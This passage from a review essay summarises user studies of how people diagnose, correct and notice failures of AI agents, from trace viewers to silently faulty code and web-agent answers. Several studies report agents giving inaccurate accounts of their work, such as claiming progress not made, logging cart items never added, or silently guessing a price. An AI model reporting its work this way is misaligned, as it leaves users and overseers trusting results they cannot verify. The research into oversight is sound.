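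Participants then had 12 minutes to find the cause of each of two failed runs, both due to a fault in the harness. In one run, the harness reported to the model that an edit had succeeded when it had never applied the edit. Log readers found the cause in 2 of 12 attempts, and AgentStepper users found it in 6 of 10. The AgentStepper group had fewer attempts because Hutter and Pradel excluded one person who already knew the agents.

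Hutter and Pradel report a statistically significant difference, but it is significant only when the two bugs are counted together. On each bug, three of five AgentStepper users and one of six log readers succeeded. If the tool made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about one time in five. For the two bugs combined, the figure is about one in twenty, but that calculation treats each person's two answers as independent.

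Even so, the tool helped much more with the bugs than with comprehension. Hutter and Pradel point out that users could see from the record of code changes that the edit had never happened, while the log readers had little evidence except the false success message. The one-sentence summaries may have helped too, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two features. But a summary of a misleading log would have repeated the false message, so the record of code changes probably mattered more for that bug. Someone without technical knowledge can sometimes make the same kind of check, for example by opening the hotel booking instead of relying on the agent's report.

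### Better diagnosis or more confidence

People's ratings of their own performance are a poor substitute for a score. AgentStepper users did barely better than log readers on the comprehension questions, yet they rated their own performance significantly higher. They did do better on the two bugs, but there the self-ratings did not differ significantly. Groups this small can easily miss a real difference, so the result for the bugs may mean little. The comprehension result is more worrying because the tool seems to have improved people's opinion of their understanding much more than the understanding itself.

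In Joshi's study, confidence and accuracy rose together, but the averages don't show how confident people were when they were wrong. Non-technical participants who read the structured report rated their confidence at 5.6 out of 7 and lost about a quarter of the marks. If those who named the wrong cause were as confident as the rest, the report had made their mistakes harder to correct.

Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DiLLS*, found a similar rise in confidence but could not check accuracy. All 12 participants were agent specialists who had built systems in which several agents work together. The runs came from Magentic-One, a Microsoft system in which one agent directs four others, and each had ended in a wrong answer. In one run, the system was asked what an acronym in a US government glossary stands for, given that the acronym is also the name of a New Testament book.

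Each participant had 20 minutes with a plain chronological log of one run and 20 minutes with DiLLS on another. DiLLS organises a run into three layers (the overall plan, the actions within it and the raw record) and marks which parts succeeded or failed. The design follows interviews with eight developers, who described doing much of this by hand. They took notes to reconstruct the plan, searched for suspicious behaviour and then tried to work out how it fitted into the run. One complained that a single agent's mistake might not matter, because a later action could make up for it.

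With DiLLS, participants reported an average of 3.67 failures per run, up from 2.25, and their confidence rose from 3.42 to 4.50 out of 5. They also noticed problems that were hard to see in the log, such as the system skipping part of its own plan. But some of the extra failures may not have been real, or may have been unrelated to the wrong answer. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no ground truth to check the reports against. They asked participants to cite evidence for each failure but did not test any of the proposed fixes.

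The DiLLS paper offers agreement between participants as further support. Three people examined each run in each format. All three identified 58% of the reported failures with DiLLS, compared with 20% with only the log. They may have been converging on the truth, but it is equally possible that DiLLS directed them to the same places, since it marks the parts that failed and a language model writes its summaries. If a summary were wrong, three people who relied on it would agree on a wrong diagnosis.

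A summary can be useful even when it's wrong. DiLLS prompts the agents to assess their own progress, and in one participant's run they reported progress when they had only found the same article again and still couldn't extract the information from it. This seemed strange to her, so she checked the details and concluded that the agents were ignoring what they had learned under earlier plans. She had built agents before, and someone without that experience might have accepted the report.

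For *XAGEN*, Wang, Koh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 practitioners at a multinational company. Two were domain experts with limited knowledge of AI, and most of the rest were developers. Everyone found the existing tools hard to learn. One interviewee said the company's specialists in search rankings could judge the agents' results by hand, but there was no automatic way to do it. So the experts could often tell that the output was bad, but working out which agent was to blame was a separate problem. A developer complained that he often couldn't tell whether the fault lay with an agent or with the ordinary code around it. Two domain experts are too few to show how such people's diagnoses differ from those of developers.

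Wang and colleagues then built XAgen, which displays a team of agents as a flowchart and has a language model judge each agent's output. Eight colleagues with varying experience of AI development used it to improve two faulty workflows, one for designing a web page and one for academic writing. They preferred it to raw logs and a commercial dashboard, but the study reported only ratings and interviews. Some participants pasted the judge's reasoning into the agents' instructions, and one found its feedback "sometimes even more thorough than my own". Copying the judge's diagnosis may be sensible when it is right, but when it is wrong, these users have no diagnosis of their own to compare it with.

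Evaluations of other trace viewers often do not ask participants why a run failed. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions 38% faster than with an existing dashboard, but the questions tested whether they could follow a run and look things up. *TraceView* (2026) asked five researchers whether they found the tool useful. The five participants in *Graphectory Viewer* (2026), some of whom had only basic knowledge of computing, got 21 of 25 answers right, but they had all used the older viewer first, so practice may explain part of the result. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) comes closer to measuring diagnosis. It had 20 people locate errors and analyse causes in ten traces, and reports gains in both accuracy and speed, but all 20 had experience with coding agents.

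### Where an answer key could come from

Experts often disagree about why a run failed, which limits the value of having them establish the cause in advance. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three people with at least a year's experience of debugging teams of agents labelled failed runs independently. Their agreement on the decisive step was 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement also varies with the kind of task. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports 91.2% agreement on the critical step in one set of tasks and 66.7% in a set of software engineering tasks, even though the annotators could consult a model's draft. Zhao and colleagues' annotators agreed more closely, but they too started from a shared draft, which may have made their answers more alike.

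Part of the disagreement is about what "the cause" means. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the earliest step at which a run went off course from the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. In the shop owner's trace, the earliest error is opening the wrong file. But the agent could still have avoided the failure at step 4 by checking the dates before labelling the total, so an annotator could reasonably choose either step. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) has annotators mark the root cause and the first visible symptom separately. A study of non-specialists could use the same two labels to distinguish people who found only the symptom from people who had no idea what went wrong.

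A researcher can avoid much of this by planting the fault. Wang and colleagues did this by setting up their workflows to produce bad results, such as a web page without its styling. They knew what was wrong, so they could have counted how many participants found it, but they left objective measures for later work. Planted faults are probably simpler than natural ones, which often involve several mistakes. For natural faults, the best check on a diagnosis may be to correct the step someone blames, rerun the agent several times and see whether it succeeds more often.

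## Studies that test whether people's corrections help

Liu and colleagues tested whether people's corrections helped the web agent that had trouble with the hotel booking. They asked six people to work out why it had failed at ordinary online errands and to rewrite its plans, then ran it again with the new plans. Its success rate rose by about five percentage points.

### Rewriting a web agent's plan

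Liu and colleagues tested an agent running on GPT-4o on six tasks, including searches for flights, homes and pets to adopt. Given only the user's request, it succeeded in 27.9% of runs, though this figure is a poor guide to how agents perform today. When they also gave it plans that software had extracted from its own successful runs, its success rate rose to 68.1%. The plans listed only the main steps, such as opening the website and searching for an item.

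All six participants used language models daily, and three were expert at writing advanced prompts, but the errands needed no special knowledge. Each participant watched recordings of three failed runs, explained aloud what had gone wrong and edited the learned plans. With their edits, the agent succeeded in 73.5% of runs.

Some or all of that 5.4-point gain could be due to chance. The 95% confidence intervals for the two averages overlap, running from 52% to 84% and from 58% to 89%. They are wide mainly because the errands varied greatly in difficulty, so the overlap doesn't rule out a real improvement. However, the paper reports no test of the difference. On flight search, the hardest errand, the edits raised success only from 42.5% to 45%.

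The work was also slow. Participants spent about five minutes per errand finding the faults and another five writing guidance, while the agent's runs averaged between 46 seconds and two and a half minutes. One participant said they could have done the errand themselves in the time it took to write such a prompt.

Liu and colleagues did not score the diagnoses. Some were uncertain, as when a participant couldn't tell whether the agent or the website was to blame for a search box that did nothing. But many were hard to get wrong because they concerned things anyone could see in the recording, such as a filter the agent had never applied.

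But as with the hotel booking, a correct description of the fault often gave the agent no new information. On Google Flights, for example, the agent chose "round trip" from a menu although the user had asked for a one-way ticket. Adding "select one-way" to the plan would only repeat the request, and the recording doesn't show why the agent clicked the wrong item.

The edits also had to help in runs other than the one that prompted them. An agent that gets stuck on a pop-up in one run may skip a filter in the next, so a fix for the pop-up helps only some of the time. Liu and colleagues also tested each plan on variants of the errand, with other cities or dates and sometimes on another website, where a tip about a particular button might not apply.

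The guidance took five forms. Participants made instructions more specific, broke them into clear steps, told the agent to verify an action before going on, listed the actions it could choose from, and added tips for pop-ups and other common problems. The paper credits clear steps, lists of actions and recovery tips with the best results. That ranking is shaky, because three participants worked on one set of errands and three on another, and the sets may not have been equally hard. It is fairer to compare people who had the same errands:

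| Errands | What the participant mainly added | Success with the edited plans |
|---|---|---|
| Flights, prices, news | Specific instructions, verification, tips | 75.0% |
| Flights, prices, news | Specific instructions | 70.0% |
| Flights, prices, news | Verification | 58.3% |
| Housing, pets, publications | Clear steps, lists of actions | 88.9% |
| Housing, pets, publications | Lists of actions, tips | 80.0% |
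| Housing, pets, publications | Specific instructions, clear steps | 68.9% |

For housing, pets and publications, both the best and the worst plans had clear steps, so clear steps can't explain the difference. The two better sets of plans both listed the available actions, which would suit an agent that has chosen an action but can't find the control for it. Still, each row covers only one person, and edits may even do harm. On housing and pets, the plans edited by the participant in the last row succeeded 73.3% of the time, compared with 80% for the original plans, a difference of about one run in fifteen.

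### Checks and fallback steps learned from failed runs

Liu and colleagues then built ReUseIt, a system that produces similar guidance without asking anyone for a diagnosis. It runs a task five times and also runs up to three variants of it five times each. A language model turns the failures into checks and the successes into fallback steps. For the flight search, a check might be that the ticket field shows what the user asked for, and the fallback might be to reopen the menu and choose again. In later runs, the model compares a screenshot with each check. If a check fails, the agent follows the fallback, retrying up to three times before asking the user for help.

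On 15 new errands, the agent succeeded in 24.2% of runs with the request alone, 48.6% with a learned plan and 70.1% with ReUseIt's checks and fallback steps. When Liu and colleagues removed the fallback steps and let the agent retry after a failed check, it succeeded in 50.1% of runs, barely more than with the learned plan. It tended to repeat its original error. A user who tells an agent "that's wrong, try again" is in effect giving it a check without a fallback step.

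These rates are rough, because another copy of GPT-4o graded the runs, and its grades matched a human's on only 78% of a sample of 45. The results also don't show that software is better than people at writing guidance, because ReUseIt could draw on as many as 20 runs of an errand, whereas the participants saw a recording of a failure. The method suits errands that an agent can repeat without consequences, unlike buying a plane ticket.

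Liu and colleagues also had nine people, four of them from the earlier study, try to improve ReUseIt's guidance for the original six errands. The agent succeeded in 86.5% of runs before the participants' changes and 87.0% after. This comparison understates their contribution because the later average leaves out two errands whose plans nobody wanted to change. On flight search, which had the most left to fix, guidance from three people raised success from 67.5% to 76.7%.

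### Going back to an earlier message

People can go back to the point where a run went wrong instead of rewriting the plan and starting the whole run again. In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) had eight people try this with AGDebugger, a tool for inspecting and editing the messages that agents send one another. All eight were researchers or graduate students at Microsoft with experience of language models, but two had never built an agent.

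The eight participants worked on two failed runs by Magentic-One, the team of five agents that also appeared in the DiLLS study. In one run, the agents were supposed to find how many times the Yankee with the most walks in 1977 had batted that season. In the other, they were supposed to find which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart. Each participant got one run and a list of errors that six earlier participants had found, so much of the diagnosis was already done. Within 30 minutes, two of the eight got the agents to the right answer.

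Of the participants' 24 edits, 14 added more specific instructions, five simplified the instructions and five changed the plan. Epperson and colleagues did not classify either of the two successful edits as adding more specific instructions. One participant had the agents write code instead of searching the web, and the other simplified the plan so that the agents sorted a table before reading an answer from it. The categories overlap, though, since the paper's example of a more specific instruction also tells an agent to sort that table.

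Going back to edit an earlier message can remove a mistake from what the model reads next, which adding an instruction does not do. Suppose the web agent misreads the table and reports the batting record of the wrong player. If the user adds "sort the table first", the model still reads the wrong name along with the new instruction, and may well return to that player. AGDebugger saves the state of every agent before each message. When the user edits an earlier message, the tool restores the agents to that moment, including the web page they had open, and continues from the edited version. The wrong name is gone from the agents' record, but the user can still see the old branch and compare it with the new one.

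However, the messages before the edited one remain, so a long record can outweigh a late edit. Epperson and colleagues suggest this as one reason some edits had no apparent effect. After several attempts, one participant resorted to capital letters to forbid the agents from summarizing a whole page. Both successful participants had edited messages near the beginning, which fits the explanation, but two people are too few to establish it.

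The study also had no comparison group that could only add instructions, so it doesn't measure how much going back helped. The agents had consistently failed both questions on their own, so the two successes were probably not luck. With a less consistent agent, a user could test an edit by returning to the same message several times, with and without the edit, and comparing how often the agent succeeds. This would separate the edit's effect from ordinary variation better than starting over, because every attempt would share the same history.

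Some actions can't be taken back. AGDebugger can restore an agent to the moment before it sent an email, but the recipient still has the email.

### Editing a plan before the agent carries it out

Epperson's participants knew that the run had failed, but a person who reviews a plan in advance has to decide whether anything is wrong with it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied this with 248 people from the recruitment site Prolific, most of whom reported some experience with language models and digital assistants. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, now a very old model, and its tools were simulated, so no money changed hands.

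The agent handled six everyday tasks. For each one, it wrote a plan and then turned every main step into a single action, such as a bank transfer. He and colleagues varied whether participants could change the plan (by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps) and whether they could intervene in its execution (by commenting on an action or choosing a different one). That made four groups of about 60 people. The plans were flawed for the three tasks that involved money or a repair, and correct for the other three.

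| Task | Plan | No involvement | Execution only | Planning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card repayment | Flawed | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| TV repair booking | Flawed | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarm setting | Correct | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flight booking | Correct | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
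| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The percentages are the share of runs with a correct result. On average, involving people made no reliable difference. Editing the plan improved results for the currency exchange but worsened them for the alarms. Intervening during execution helped with the trip to Japan, where the agent usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request, but more than three quarters of the people who could intervene still ended up with the wrong result. He and colleagues also report a rate of 58% for people involved in both stages, but this leaves out the cases where editing had made the plan worse, so it includes the benefit of editing without the harm.

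The currency exchange shows how a plausible plan can mislead. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. The plan's first main step was to log in, and its second was to conduct the transactions, both of which were listed underneath with the correct amounts. But the software turned each main step into one action, so the agent bought the euros and never sold the dollars. The fix was to split the second step in two. The participants' tutorial had covered the one-action rule, but anyone who read the plan as instructions for a person would find nothing missing.

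He and colleagues expected that editing would make people more critical of the plans, much as debugging does. They asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome, and counted trust in a correct plan or distrust of a flawed one as calibrated. About 50% of answers were calibrated in all four groups. Three of the six plans were flawed, so a person who trusted every plan would also score 50%. Participants who had no involvement distrusted 14% of the flawed plans and 13% of the correct ones, so their distrust was almost unrelated to whether a plan was flawed.

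The scores on this measure show that people couldn't recognise a flawed plan, which is different from misjudging the agent's chances of success. The plan for the credit card repayment was flawed, yet the agent working alone succeeded 78% of the time, so it was quite reasonable to trust it to produce a correct outcome. The plan for the trip was correct, but the result was almost always wrong. The flawed plans also all belonged to the tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier, so the effects of risk and plan quality can't be separated.

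People noticed more after the agent had acted. In the group with no involvement, 11% had distrusted the currency plan, but 48% distrusted the result. The other 52% trusted the result, although it was wrong every time. The missing sale was presumably easier to spot in the agent's actions than in its plan. Even participants who were allowed to edit plans could not use what they learned from the result, because nobody could go back to a plan once execution had begun. One participant, who had mostly left the plans alone because they looked fine, asked to be able to test a plan, observe the result and then revise the plan.

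Users' edits can make a correct plan worse. Some decline in the scores of correct plans was to be expected, since a perfect score can't improve, but in the alarm task the agent also succeeded less often. Its success rate fell from 95% to 75% among people who could edit the plan and then had to let the agent run. Across the study, participants used the delete button 394 times, added a step 183 times and split one 126 times. Some complained that the plans were too detailed, but in this system those details specified which times or account numbers to use, so deleting a line that looked redundant could remove something the agent needed. This probably explains the drop in the alarm task, though He and colleagues didn't test it.

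Involvement had other drawbacks. People who could edit the plans found the tasks more mentally demanding and more frustrating. They also had less confidence in the plans, but were no better at telling which plans to trust.

### Feedback on the finished picture alone

Someone who can't read code may have only the finished product to judge. In *The Observability Gap*, Wang and Wang (2026) restricted a human evaluator in this way. An agent that used Claude models wrote scripts for Blender, a 3D graphics program, to build a scene with a house, two or three trees and one or two cars. The evaluator commented on the resulting picture. To succeed, a scene had to contain every object, each at a plausible size, standing on the ground and not overlapping anything else.

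Wang and Wang tried three levels of instruction, from a general description of the scene to a named method for detecting collisions. The agent failed in all ten runs at each level. In the clearest example, it alternated between two faults. When the evaluator pointed out that some of the trees or cars were missing from the picture, the agent rewrote its script and all the objects appeared, but some overlapped the house. When the evaluator pointed out the overlap, the agent changed the script again and objects went missing once more.

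Both faults came from the list of things that a new object was not allowed to touch. The script had included the ground, which any standing tree touches, so it rejected every position it tried and eventually ran out of time. After the complaint about missing objects, the agent left the house off the list, which let it place everything but also let things overlap the house. After the complaint about overlaps, it put everything back on the list, including the ground.

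The evaluator's comments were accurate, but a missing tree can have many causes. The script might never have loaded the tree, placed it outside the picture, or stopped searching before finding a free spot. All three would produce the same picture but need different repairs. An evaluator who reports only that a tree is missing leaves the agent to guess the cause, and a wrong guess can break something that worked.

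Wang and Wang then added one sentence to the instructions, telling the agent to leave the ground out of its collision checks. In each of three new tests, the agent produced a successful scene within three rounds. So it could correct the problem once someone had told it the right cause.

This is less conclusive than it sounds. The three failing groups got two rounds each, while the successful tests got more. In the example of the two alternating faults, the instructions told the agent to check for collisions against all objects in the scene, and it arguably did so. Groups with vaguer instructions also failed, so that wording can't be the whole explanation. The paper also notes that the agent treated each comment as a separate request, without remembering earlier ones. An agent that remembered both complaints might have found the answer from the same feedback. The experiment also had only one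 evaluator and one kind of scene.

The added sentence also came from people who already knew the answer, so it doesn't show that a non-programmer would have found the cause by looking at the code. Wang and Wang suggest showing users signals from inside the run, such as timeouts and repeated collisions. A message saying that the script had rejected every position because it touched the ground would have given the evaluator the cause in plain words, but they haven't tested whether showing such signals works.

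### What makes a correction work

A correction has to address the right cause. In the Blender case, an accurate complaint achieved little because it didn't. A correction also has to be at the right level of detail, which is hard to judge. Two of the six people who edited the web agent's plans said they didn't know how specific to be. More detail isn't always better, because the details can be wrong, as they were in the instruction about collisions.

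Corrections seem to help when each instruction matches something the agent can do in one go. Some of Epperson's participants told the web agent in Magentic-One to visit three websites and then report back. A human assistant could do that easily, but this agent could handle only one task per instruction, so the edits failed. The currency plan failed for much the same reason. In both cases the limit came from how the developers had built the system, and people could not tell from the wording of the instruction that it existed. Epperson and colleagues found that people who knew how the agents worked internally could steer them more easily.

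Finally, the agent must be able to carry out the correction. Even when the plan in He and colleagues' study was perfect, about a third of the runs gave a wrong result. In nearly half of those failures, the agent filled in a wrong value, such as a date or an amount, and in nearly half it produced no valid action. Newer models would probably make far fewer of these mistakes, but when an agent does make them, rewording the plan is unlikely to help and the user has to step in. Participants who could intervene seem to have concluded the same, since they chose an action by hand 445 times and gave the agent written feedback 254 times.

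## Experiments in which nothing announces the failure

In most of the studies of diagnosis and correction, participants knew from the start that the run had failed. But if a wrong result looks right, the user accepts it and never starts to diagnose it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies real incidents, describes cases in which nothing about the output showed that it was wrong. The mistake was discovered only when somebody outside the interaction checked the output or acted on it.

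To find out how often people notice such mistakes on their own, researchers have to know that the output is wrong and not tell the participants.

### Code that passes its tests and is still wrong

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people use a coding agent to write six short functions in the programming language Python. The functions were of the kind a gym might need, such as one that adds up members' bills. All the participants knew some Python: seven were advanced, 23 were intermediate, and six were beginners who could read and write simple scripts. The beginners come closest to non-specialists.

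The researchers decided in advance which of the agent's functions would be wrong, so the results don't depend on how good a particular model was. Each participant did two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent wrote one correct function, one with a silent fault and one with a visible fault. Participants had to run hidden tests and pass them before submitting their work. The correct code and the silently faulty code both passed, while the visibly faulty code failed and a comment explained what was wrong. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functionality. Participants could also read and edit the code, try it on their own examples and question the agent.

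Participants readily dealt with the visible faults, though the comment had already given them much of the diagnosis. The silent faults were much harder. Participants fixed 10 of 36 in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second.

Between the rounds, the researchers gave participants ground-truth feedback on how their first three solutions had performed. One person had thought all three were right, learned that one had failed, and checked more thoroughly afterwards in case there was "a trap in the questions". The feedback probably explains part of the improvement, but participants had also had more practice by then, and no comparison group went without the feedback. Someone using an agent at work would rarely get such feedback after three tasks.

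People with more skill in Python fixed more of the silent faults. Beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. The beginners fixed two faults out of twelve, so one more fix would have raised their figure to 25%. The trend across all 36 people is more believable than any of the three percentages, but it is modest (a correlation of 0.34).

In this experiment, experience with agents had no detectable link with success. In Hutter and Pradel's debugging study, by contrast, people who knew agents better generally understood traces better. The fault here was in the code, and delegating a lot of work to agents doesn't teach people to read code.

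Participants' confidence barely indicated whether they had missed a silent fault. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had caught the fault. After they learned their first-round results, their average confidence on these tasks fell only from 4.17 to 4.09.

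Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen people caught one silent fault and missed the other, and ten of them gave the higher rating to the task where they had caught the fault. But finding a fault may itself make people feel they were thorough. Participants also spent longer on tasks where they caught the fault, an average of 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 where they missed it, but some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

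A larger study found much the same mismatch between confidence and accuracy. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge lines of code, written by older OpenAI models, that state what must be true of a function's result. The programmers judged 74% of the correct lines accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the same as guessing, and they were equally confident about both.

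Programmers can use such lines as tests, but a user who asks an agent to test its own code may be unable to judge the tests either. Explanations in plain English didn't help overall. People with poor explanations were less accurate than people with exact ones, and more confident than people with none. A poor explanation could therefore mislead users who can't read the code itself.

### Where the checking broke down

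The billing task shows what it took to catch a silent fault. The function had to work out what each member owed from a list of approved charges, refunds and cancelled charges. A cancelled charge should count for nothing, while a refund should reduce the total. The faulty code ignored both. With some invented amounts, the difference looks like this:

| Items on the member's account | Total from correct code | Total from faulty code |
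|---|---|---|
| $50 charge | $50 | $50 |
| $50 charge, and a $30 charge that was cancelled | $50 | $50 |
| $50 charge, then a $50 refund | $0 | $50 |

The first two tests look like reasonable checks, but the faulty code passes both. Only the third exposes the fault. Someone who has worked at a till could think of that test without knowing any Python, but would still need a way to run it.

This was the easiest of the six silent faults, and 9 of 12 people fixed it. Only 1 of 12 fixed the hardest, in a function that merges overlapping classes held in the same room. The faulty code also merged back-to-back classes, so exposing the fault required a test with one class ending at, say, ten o'clock and another starting at ten. People spent longer on the merging task than on billing (8.7 minutes against 6.1), so haste doesn't explain the difference. The billing brief mentioned refunds, which may have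 prompted people to try one, whereas checking exact boundaries between times is a habit that mostly programmers learn. Because the catch rate varied so widely between faults, the overall rate of 39% depends as much on which faults were tested as on the people.

Dissanayake and colleagues then traced how far each of the 71 attempts got:

| What the participant did | Round 1 (36 attempts) | Round 2 (35 attempts) |
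|---|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the fault | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it | 10 | 18 |

(The last row includes two faults that people fixed without going through the earlier steps.)

Nearly everyone checked something, but in 23 attempts the extra checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own solution. One participant saw the code pass the tests and the example and said, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Another noticed that the supplied example never mixed capital and small letters, although the function was supposed to treat them alike. That participant tried a mixed-case input, and the code failed.

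In five attempts, four of them in the first round, participants produced output that exposed the fault but didn't realise what it meant. The statistical evidence that participants got better at recognising faults between the rounds is stronger than the evidence for an increase in relevant checks, which could be chance. This would make sense if the feedback had mainly made people suspicious. Someone who expects the code to be right may not notice that a $50 balance after a full refund is wrong.

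People who caught the fault also spent 62% of their time not typing, compared with 43% for people who missed it. They may have been reading or thinking. A log of clicks and keystrokes would therefore have been a poor way to tell who was supervising the agent well.

### How long a visible failure keeps people alert

In interviews before the experiment, one regular AI user told Dissanayake and colleagues that a citation to a non-existent article had "snapped me out of it". The experiment let the researchers test whether a visible failure makes people more careful with the next piece of work.

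Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 (9.1%) when the agent produced one correct function in between. The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. They suggest that a visible failure revives people's attention but that a single success may be enough to dull it again. They call the evidence suggestive because only six people were in the group with a correct function in between.

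Participants also caught 39% of the silent faults that came before the visible failure in the same round. If their alertness had worn off after a correct task, the group of six should have caught about the same share, but they caught far less. Most of the gap therefore comes from that group's surprisingly low score, not from a large boost after a visible failure.

The score is also uncertain. Dissanayake and colleagues report that people caught 40% of the silent faults that followed a visible failure, which would be 14 of 35, but the catches in the two groups add up to 13. If the missing catch belongs to the group of six, their score doubles from one to two. One correct task is also a very short record. Other experiments follow how trust changes over many rounds of advice.

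### A guessed price for aquarium tickets

Code is unusual in that a test can show whether it works. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web agent that answers ordinary questions, where users have only the answer and the trace to judge by. The agent, Microsoft's Magentic-UI, displays its plan, actions, screenshots and a final summary. Each study had 12 participants, all of whom worked for a large technology company and had experience with agents, so they knew more about how agents work than most people do.

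In the first study, participants gave the agent three jobs at once. One was to calculate how much a family with two adults and children aged five and two would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they visited four times a year. Ten of the 12 final answers were wrong.

In six of the runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated one. If the estimate for the five-year-old was $5 too low, the cost of four visits would be $20 too low, and so would the saving. The answer would still be a tidy dollar amount, and the arithmetic would be correct. Three of the six people affected noticed the guess, but none of those three went on to get the right answer.

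Part of the difficulty was deciding which price was right. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and the people who noticed disagreed about whether to use the average, the highest or the weekend price. Washington State residents could get another price, and the agent had assumed the family lived elsewhere. Two participants realised this, one because the agent asked and one because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Another decided "I'm just gonna trust it" after noticing that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website.

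So a silent failure can still be visible. Some of these clues were on the screen, but participants found the traces long and repetitive, and they had two other jobs running. In one of those jobs, the agent was supposed to fill a food order. It logged that it had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. Checking the cart would have been quicker than reading the log and would have revealed the mistake.

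### Displays meant to make checking easier

Because the traces were too long to read, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three kinds of summary. The first was a flowchart of what the agent had done. The second was a written justification of the answer, with links to screenshots as citations. The third listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made, such as that a family buying museum passes didn't want passes for guests.

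Twelve employees, eight of them from the first study, used these summaries to judge finished runs by an agent on GPT-4o, now an old model:

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

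The scores of 39% and 65% correspond to 9 and 15 correct judgments out of 23. Each display also had its own three questions, so the flowchart's may have been harder. The table is a reason to test the third design further, and the researchers used it that way.

Still, a flowchart lets some errors through because it can reveal a missing step but not necessarily a step done badly. One question asked for Yellowstone hikes recommended by people with children, and one participant noticed that the agent had never checked whether the reviewers had children. If the agent had checked but misread the reviews, the flowchart would have looked correct.

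Some participants couldn't relate the list of requirements to what the agent had done, and they went back to the full trace more often than with the other displays. That may partly explain why they found more errors.

For the third study, the researchers combined the list with the trace, so that a user could click on a requirement and see the relevant text and screenshots. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. The researchers wrote these labels by hand but followed the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent falsely claimed to have met got a green tick. Twelve new employees used either the ordinary trace or the new display to judge answers from an agent running on GPT-5. Half of the answers were wrong.

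Participants took an average of 230 seconds to correctly spot an error with the new display, compared with 271 seconds with the trace. Their accuracy over all answers rose only from 72.9% with the trace to 77.1% with the new display, or from 35 to 37 correct judgments out of 48. The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the improvement came from rejecting two fewer right answers.

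Their confidence in the errors they missed changed more, rising from 3.64 to 4.82 on a seven-point scale, while their confidence in the right answers they accepted fell slightly, from 5.05 to 4.71. With the ordinary trace, people had been noticeably less sure about the wrong answers they accepted than about the right ones, and might have gone back to check the wrong ones. That difference disappeared with the new display.

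These averages are based on 11 missed errors for each display. The confidence interval for the rise in confidence runs from almost no effect to a very large one, and the interval for the gain in speed includes zero. Both results are uncertain, but there is no sign that the new display helped anyone catch more errors.

Participants could also use a browser freely, and many redid the task themselves. Several said they wouldn't do this in daily life, especially for something unimportant, so the everyday rate may be even lower than 13 out of 24.

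Like the programmers who reran the supplied example, participants often checked what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic or whether the text matched the screenshots. For one question about Apple's board of directors, the agent named one person when three met the description. Every screenshot could support that name without showing that two others were missing. One participant said they could check particular facts but had to trust that the agent had searched completely.

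### Why a reasonable process is weak evidence

When participants in the second study accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". The people who accepted faulty code because it had passed its tests reasoned similarly, treating signs that the work had gone well as evidence that the result was right. He and colleagues suspected that plausible plans had misled their participants for the same reason.

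Judging an answer by the process behind it makes some sense, and some participants did find errors by following the process. The value of this check depends on how often wrong runs also look reasonable. Suppose an agent gets 700 of 1,000 tasks right, and its process looks reasonable in 95% of the right runs and 85% of the wrong ones. Then 665 right runs and 255 wrong runs look reasonable. A user who sees a reasonable process should be about 72% sure of the answer, compared with 70% before looking. If only 20% of the wrong runs looked reasonable, the user could be about 92% sure.

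Agents are probably closer to the first case, since one bad step can ruin a long run that otherwise reads well. The refund test is much stronger evidence, because code that ignores refunds will always fail it.

The same goes for passing a set of tests. In the coding experiment, passing gave no information about the silent faults, because the researchers had chosen faults that would pass. Ordinary tests rule out some errors, but even a large number of them can miss others. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes an agent system in daily use that ran 4,286 tests, all of which passed during most of its silent failures. The failures in the paper are largely ones that the tests had missed, so they can't show how often tests miss errors. The most productive way to find these failures was for a person to look at the product as a user would, which doesn't require knowing how the system works.

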